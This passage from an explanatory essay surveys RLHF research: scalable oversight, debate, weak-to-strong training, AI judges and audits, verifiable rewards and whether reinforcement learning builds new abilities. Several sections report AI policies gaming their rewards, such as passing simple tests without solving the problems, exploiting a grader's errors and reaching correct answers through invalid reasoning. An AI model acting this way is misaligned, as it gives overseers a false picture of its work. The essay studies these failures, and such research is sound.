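Hiding half the criteria only partly prevented the decline in a stronger judge's score on science questions. By step 600, the score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were hidden. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the complementary approach of repairing defects in the rubric before training starts.

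### Giving human judges better evidence

In scalable oversight, a person still gives the verdict, but an AI system makes the evidence easier to assess. One example is the critic in Leike's bug-finding experiment, which was trained with RLHF on ChatGPT answers in which contractors had inserted and recorded bugs. It became much better at finding them, and Leike guessed that a similar improvement would otherwise have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. But the test used the same kind of inserted bugs as the training, and the evidence that the critic helped human judges was inconclusive.

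In the 45-second maths experiment, Leike's team also changed the answers instead of adding a critic. One model tried to solve school maths problems correctly, a second tried to solve them incorrectly, and both tried to convince a small third model that their solutions were right. The third model learned to tell right from wrong, so the honest solver got more reward for solutions that were easy to check. As this training went on, people judged the solutions faster and more accurately, whereas training for correctness alone had made their judgements less accurate. However, the solver ended up well short of the accuracy it could have reached.

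In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. A judge who could not assess a long argument may still be able to follow a dispute about its weakest step. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

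This is some evidence that people can judge questions they could not answer alone. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, a single model argued for its answer and nobody pointed out its fabrications. But the judges in the debates lacked only the text, and the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting it. Debaters arguing over a thirty-year flood-defence plan would have no such text to quote.

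In a more recent study of everyday labelling, Liu and colleagues gave annotators different amounts of help and trained a reward model on each set of labels. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what the user wanted and how to choose, and 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and a protocol for using them. Most of the questions had answers that a person could look up or test, so the experiment is good evidence that tools improve labels on such questions, but weak evidence about harder ones.

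All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. A stronger critic might help people more, as Leike expected when he suggested repeating the bug-finding test with a better model, but a stronger policy might produce bugs that are harder to explain.

### From easier tasks to harder ones

People may not need to judge the hardest tasks if a model can learn what they want from easier ones. Researchers cannot test this directly on tasks that nobody can judge, so OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiment used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. The researchers trained a larger model on those labels to see whether it would copy the mistakes or work out what the labels were supposed to mean.

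A common measure is the share of the gap that the larger model closes:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90% (invented figures), the student has closed 40% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On various language tasks, students clearly outperformed their supervisors, even when the student had used up to 10,000 times as much pretraining compute, but as reward models they hardly improved on their supervisors. Leike called this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because people will eventually be the weak supervisors. He added that the comparison is only an analogy, since people differ from small models. He also noted that in 2024 people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

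Results on mathematics are more encouraging. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on easier competition problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. This improved performance on the harder problems without any human supervision on them. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because easy and hard proofs obey the same rules, whereas a reward model trained on short summaries learns much less about what makes a flood-defence plan good.

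The 2026 rubric experiments give another reason for caution. Weak-to-strong training works only if the student ignores its supervisor's mistakes, but reinforcement learning rewards the policy for finding them. Larger policies did not ignore the grader's errors when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the weak grader's share of mistaken new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

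Of the five methods, only scalable oversight and generalisation have any direct evidence of working on tasks beyond the supervisor's own ability. That evidence comes from tasks involving stories, mathematics and other subjects where the experimenters knew the right answer.

### Can audits catch shared blind spots?

An AI judge and the policy it scores have often learned from much the same text, and may have started as the same model. If both contain the same false belief about a drug, the policy will write it and the judge will accept it. In the rubric experiments, the strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. This suggests that a better judge may still make the same kinds of mistakes, only less often.

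Defenders of AI judges can reply that developers can also audit the policy with a judge it has never trained against. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps with a model that cost 20 times as much as their training judge, and could see when the second judge's score began to fall. Stopping there would have been wise, but they could not have identified that point from the training score. Because both judges applied written rubrics, however, the audit could not detect problems that the rubrics left out.

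Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be detected without a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped rising partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked.

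People still have to check the AI panel's verdicts. On single criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison with human experts for the overall verdicts, which favoured the untrained model, so those verdicts may partly reflect preferences that the panel's three models share.

A human audit is cheap compared with human labelling. Having experts spend two hours on each of 200 outputs that the AI judge approved would cost $42,000 at $105 an hour. If 10% of approved outputs have a serious flaw that experts can recognise, the experts should find about 20. If only 1% do, they should find about two, with a 13% chance of finding none. The developer can repeat the audit as the policy changes, but repeatedly adjusting the training until the audit looks good effectively trains the policy against the auditors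 as well.

The auditors must also do the work themselves. The contractor whose time limit fell to three and a half hours was writing problems meant to defeat a model, and her employer forbade the use of AI. She told 凤凰网 that she turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help. If auditors under similar pressure do the same, their checks may have the same blind spots they were meant to find.

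For tasks where even experts cannot recognise the better output, Leike proposes testing judges on outputs that have deliberately been made worse. A developer could take a flood-defence plan, halve its estimate of the river's peak flow, and ask the judge to choose between the two versions. Nobody has to know how good the original plan is, because the altered one is almost certainly worse. If the judge often chooses the altered plan, it cannot be relied on to catch errors of that kind. The inserted flaws have to resemble the policy's real mistakes, which is difficult, so Leike also suggests training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

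## How does RLHF compare with other rewards that do not rely on imitation?

On some tasks, a program can check the policy's answer and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. Like the reward in RLHF, this verifiable reward is non-imitative, but it depends on whether the answer passes the check rather than on a judge's opinion.

### From Tülu 3 to current reasoning models

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to Tülu 3, an open project that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, learned from rewards for correct maths answers and from compiler feedback on code. *CAPE* (2025) notes that this could teach a model to reason without preference labels. Verifiable rewards have since become the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought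 before they answer.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, the check scores them, and each answer gets the weight

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9 and the others −0.26, so a rare correct answer has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, as in RLHF when every answer is equally bad. The same happens if all 16 are correct.

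### Millions of rollouts from one set of answers

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours) for the study in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on maths problems for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. The paper is ambiguous about the batch size, but on the lower reading of 2,048 attempts per step, the model made about 15 million attempts. Each took about 24 seconds of GPU time, including the training on it. If people had spent five minutes judging each attempt, they would have needed about 1.3 million hours.

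The problems came from a collection of about 53,000, so each known answer was used to score roughly 290 attempts on average. A reward model can also score millions of rollouts with little compute, but RLHF needs new labels as the policy changes, while the correct answer to a maths problem stays the same.

Developers have used this advantage to devote far more computing to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in this computing from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

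The returns still diminish. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of correct answers, R, to the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C is the computing used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With the invented values R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, M = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the model reaches 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 10,000 and 58% after 20,000. Another 20,000 hours adds less than 2 percentage points.

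In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000. The ceiling also depended on factors other than the reward. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer chains of thought also raised it, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's training compute.

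RLHF has looked worse than other rewards that do not rely on imitation. Hou and colleagues concluded in 2024 that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments true quality eventually fell instead of levelling off. But Khatri and colleagues measured progress on held-out problems with the same kind of check they used in training, so their curves could not show anything that the check misses.

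### Which tasks have a check?

Besides arithmetic and code, programs can check formal proofs, solutions to chess puzzles and answers to some science questions. They can also check simple requirements on writing, such as a word limit.

Experts can make more questions checkable by writing a reference answer for each one. *CAPE* cites work in which different models largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry, economics and education matched such references. A model checks the answers, so the method is partly AI feedback, and someone still has to write every reference. The method suits a medical question with one right dose much better than a request for a eulogy, which has no single right answer.

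### Karpathy's Go example

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made an influential case against RLHF in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). He imagines DeepMind using RLHF to train AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Labellers would have picked the board position they preferred from each of many pairs. A reward model would have learned from perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and the program would have learned to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. The real AlphaGo learned from winning and losing, and eventually surpassed the best human players.

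Karpathy gives two reasons why the RLHF version would have done much worse. The labellers' impressions could be misleading, because a position can look good and still lose. The program would also soon find strange positions that score highly by accident, because the reward model has never seen anything like them. For a language model, he says, the equivalent may be an answer that only repeats the word "the". Developers can add such answers to the training data, but the policy will find others, so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

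The experiments on overoptimisation support his second reason, although developers can train for longer than he implies if they collect fresh labels. Fresh labels cannot fix the problem behind his first reason, because they come from people with the same misleading impressions.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous technical question, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Reinforcement learning has since worked at scale in reasoning models, on tasks where answers can be checked. Much of the code-rewriting example can be checked this way, because a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but there is still no such test for a joke.

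Andrej Karpathy accepts that RLHF is useful, because an average labeller who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several. He has since become sceptical of reinforcement learning for language models more generally, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions to go far beyond human knowledge. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using feedback from a program that checks whether each step is valid.

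Silver and Sutton object to RLHF because it relies on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone sees its effects. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that people fail to appreciate. In RLHF, such a strategy gets a low score, and training makes it less likely. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment.

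The claim that human judgement limits RLHF goes further than the evidence supports if it means that RLHF cannot surpass people. Judges can recognise a better summary than any in the demonstrations, and critics or search tools let them recognise more. But the claim holds for strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. A flood-defence plan that looks foolish to every engineer would lose every comparison, even if it would have worked best.

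For Silver and Sutton, a grounded reward can still come from a person, such as someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty, or who says how tired they felt after exercising. A judge who only read the recipe would have to guess how the cake tasted. Human feedback can therefore avoid their objection if it comes after the consequences rather than before them.

A grounded reward still has to come late enough and measure the right thing. The thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update were grounded in the sense that real users gave them after reading the answer, but they came too early to reflect the answer's later effects.

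### What people still have to decide

Many things people want from a model cannot be checked automatically. Most customer requests in the InstructGPT project were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. People now use models much more for programming, but a company that trained only on checkable tasks would still have no direct reward for advice, tone or tact.

People still have to make choices when a task is checkable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check an answer doesn't settle what to reward or by how much. A developer may also care about style, consistency or the length of the reasoning. Silver and Sutton propose using a high-level objective to represent human goals, and a learned reward function to select and combine signals from the environment to serve that objective. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post on their paper, objects that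 they do not explain how this would work, for example when two signals conflict.

Policies can also exploit automatic checks. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came entirely from tests, and the policy learned to pass simple tests without becoming noticeably better at solving the problems. Writing better tests requires someone to foresee what a policy will exploit, so automatic checks also depend on human judgement.

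A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the solutions to some competition problems that a model rarely got right. The trained model reached the right answer to six of them, but wrote at least one valid solution for only four. A check of the final answer would also have rewarded the correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

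### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Silver and Sutton expect reinforcement learning to discover things that people do not know. Yue and colleagues dispute that current training on language models does this. They compared models before and after training with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of a success in k attempts is

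1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the invented example below, training makes the model much more reliable on the first of two problems, but the model no longer solves the second at all.

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one maths test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The starting models were also already fairly likely to write the trained models' solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. When a small model instead learned to imitate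 a stronger model's solutions, it improved at every k.

They conclude that the training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They leave open whether longer training, better exploration or tasks with many steps would change this.

Among the replies is ProRL, a 2025 project cited by Khatri and colleagues, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, however, the model first imitated a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of its ability. The result therefore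 shows that a little imitation can enable reinforcement learning to improve on the starting model, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning discovers new solutions on its own.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess puzzles to track the probability a model gave each move. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also made wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved for the larger models.

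These chess results are consistent with both views. A move with a probability of 1% rarely appears in ordinary play, but it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. Shen and colleagues can call it a discovery, while Yue and colleagues would count it as something the model could already do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simple steps until the model can chain them together. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,100 attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 8%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time, which is a new ability for anyone using the model, even though none of the steps is new.

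Lambert takes a view closer to elicitation, the idea that later training draws out what pretraining has already put in. In *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his book, he adapts an old analogy that compares pretraining on internet text to the bulk of a cake, supervised fine-tuning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. He writes that the model learns just "a few bits" from the last stage. The chess experiments support him in one respect, since models with more pretraining both did better after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The same was true in a test with a 1-billion-parameter maths model. But the analogy fits less well with another result. As total compute grew, the best results came from devoting a larger share of it to reinforcement learning, and for a small chess model that share rose from 5% to 32%.

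Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. The evidence is fairly consistent that current training depends heavily on what the starting model can sometimes do, and that training can make rare successes common. It is still unclear whether much longer training can go beyond that.

### What this means for RLHF

None of these experiments trained on human preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. But RLHF uses the same kind of update, which can only reinforce outputs the policy produces. If training with an exact check mostly strengthens existing abilities, training on noisy comparison labels is unlikely to create more new ones. RLHF also depends on judges recognising the rare good answer when it appears.

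Only bringing out abilities that a pretrained model already has is less disappointing for RLHF than for mathematical discovery. Pretraining data contains many clear explanations and polite refusals, and RLHF is often meant just to make the model write them reliably.

High pass@k is also less useful when answers can't be checked automatically. A proof checker can pick out a valid proof from 256 attempts, but someone who needs a eulogy would have to read all 256 drafts to choose one. On tasks without a checker, making the first answer good is most of what the user wants, even if the model could already have produced that answer among many samples.

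### How current training combines the signals

Leading developers publish few details of their reward mixtures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's training uses human preferences. Lambert's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists instruction tuning, preference tuning and training on verifiable rewards as the parts of post-training. On this account, RLHF is used for aims that are easy to judge but hard to write as a formula, while verifiable rewards are used for tasks with a clear test. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* adds rubrics for open-ended tasks. It also mentions rewards for qualities other than correctness, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi.

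The ByteDance team mentioned earlier used automatic checks for some tasks and reward models for others in a single training run. Hou and colleagues trained one reward model on both people's preferences and right-or-wrong labels. About 40% of the data came from general chat and the rest from maths and code.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines three scores for each answer: one from a rubric, one for overall quality, and one from small programs that check surface requirements. The overall score counts for less as training goes on, on the theory that it is most useful while the answers are still poor. The method has no special way to handle strong disagreement between the scores.

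Such disagreements can decide what the policy learns. In an invented example, program A passes its tests but scores 0.2 for readability, while program B fails but scores 0.9. If the tests count for 70% of the reward and readability for 30%, A gets 0.76 and B gets 0.27. If the weights are reversed, B gets 0.63 and A gets 0.44. The developer cannot determine which weights to use from the tests or the readability score.

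The table compares four sources of reward. Some entries come from the experiments and prices above, and others are estimates.

| | Human labels | AI feedback | Verifiable rewards | Real-world outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Anything that people can judge reliably | Anything that a model can judge reliably | Maths with known answers, code with tests, formal proofs, games | Anything with a measurable result |
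| Cost per score | From under 1 cent for a game clip to about $86 for professional work | One or more model calls, plus a share of the cost of any rubric | Usually tiny, once somebody has written the test or answer | From almost nothing for a click to millions for a construction project |
| Delay | Seconds to hours, or longer for very long tasks | Usually seconds | Usually seconds, but longer for large programs | Seconds to decades |
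| Ceiling | What judges can recognise with the time and tools they have | What the judging model can recognise | What the check measures, if the policy sometimes succeeds | What the outcome measures, if the policy sometimes succeeds |
| Typical failure | Persuasive answers with hidden flaws | Errors that the judge and the policy share | Answers that pass the check without solving the problem | A quick measure, such as a thumbs-up, that misses later harm |
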